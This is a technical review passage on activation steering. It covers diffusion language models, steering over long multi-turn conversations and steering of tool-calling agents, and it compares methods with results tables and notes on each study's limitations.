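*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) steered diffusion language models by adding SAE features at each of 30 denoising steps. Its score combines concept expression with low perplexity, which has less weight. At its best layer, the diffusion model Dream-7B scored 0.38, compared with 0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model. Repeated steering could explain part of the difference, because the researchers tried the same range of strengths in both models but steered each position in Dream up to 30 times. They steered all positions in Dream but only masked positions in LLaDA, another diffusion model, so the results don't show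 which positions are better to steer.

Steering a diffusion model at every denoising step can be wasteful because attributes form at different times. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) tracked SAE features for topic, sentiment and style in four diffusion models. In MDLM, one of the two smallest models, the topic features had completed half their growth after 2% of the steps, and the sentiment features after 23%. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter of the steps. The paper's method steers each attribute hardest at the stages where its features normally grow fastest.

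Each cell below gives a classifier's average confidence that the text has the target attribute, followed by a fluency score from 1 to 5.

| Model | Unsteered | Prompting | Difference in means | SAE features, every step | SAE features, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2%, 2.32 | – | 69.9%, 1.34 | 89.5%, 2.06 | 89.1%, 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33.4%, 2.23 | – | 97.1%, 2.12 | 97.7%, 2.00 | 89.1%, 2.17 |
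| LLaDA | 35.1%, 3.56 | 63.6%, 3.15 | 52.8%, 3.41 | 95.0%, 2.56 | 84.8%, 2.97 |
| Dream | 30.8%, 3.75 | 54.1%, 3.57 | 95.5%, 2.96 | 99.5%, 2.05 | 98.8%, 2.21 |

No method was best throughout. In Dream, steering with the difference in means came close to steering with SAE features on confidence and produced much more fluent text. Prompting had a weaker effect than AxBench's results might suggest, but the models here had to continue short openings such as "I think this is" rather than answer requests.

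The evidence for scheduling is also mixed. Scheduled steering gave better quality than constant steering in 82% of comparisons at equal confidence, but higher confidence in only 47% of comparisons at equal quality.

Diffusion models also add a seventh choice, because at each step the sampler decides which provisional tokens to make permanent. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) ranked tokens using both the model's confidence in each token and how much a sentiment classifier's score would drop if that token were deleted.

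With equal weight on both, this ranking raised Dream-7B's score for negative sentiment from 0.30 to 0.71. A difference-in-means vector raised it to 0.44, and the ranking and vector together raised it to 0.80. The ranking alone increased perplexity by only about one point. The researchers tested the vector at just one strength, so a stronger one might have matched the ranking. In one speed test, the ranking made generation 49% slower.

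All three studies judged text quality mainly by perplexity or fluency, so it is unclear how much steering affects a diffusion model's knowledge or reasoning.

### Long conversations and agents

Steering every token in a long conversation fills the key-value cache with edited entries. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts for 20 turns and counted the replies that were fluent and expressed the intended concept.

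| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Their subspace-filtered vector | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 36% | 10% |

Contrastive activation addition made the model repeat itself in loops, while the system prompt kept the text fluent but gradually lost its influence. The researchers tuned every steering method on the first turn, so a lower strength might have worked better over later turns.

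An instruction loses its effect much faster if the user gives it only once. *DIAL* (2026), which steers every token with a trained adapter, named the concept only in the first turn. By turn 10, the concept score was 0.20 with prompting, barely above the unsteered model's 0.16. With steering it was 0.69, down from 1.13 at turn 2. The system prompt in Xenos and colleagues' test lost much less of its effect, so using one may avoid much of this loss without steering.

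Scoring each reply separately can miss repetition between turns. For conversations with Llama-3.3-70B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* proposes counting sentences that closely match earlier ones. It also counts them for the unsteered model, because repetition tends to rise as any conversation gets longer.

Another question is whether a vector found in simple prompts still works when a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a direction that affects whether a model calls a tool. The direction still worked with new tasks, interfaces and kinds of request, including on τ²-Bench, a benchmark for agents, but for some new domains the researchers had to recalibrate its strength on fresh examples.

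*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes in its subtitle that a single comparison between chat and agent tasks can't show what has changed. If a vector at strength α = 2 has half the effect in an agent task that it has in chat, it may need a higher strength there, or it may be unable to produce the full effect at any strength. Testing several strengths in both settings would distinguish these cases.

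Researchers would also need to measure whether the agent completes its whole task, since small side effects can add up. If steering caused an independent 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, about 40% of otherwise successful 50-step tasks would fail.
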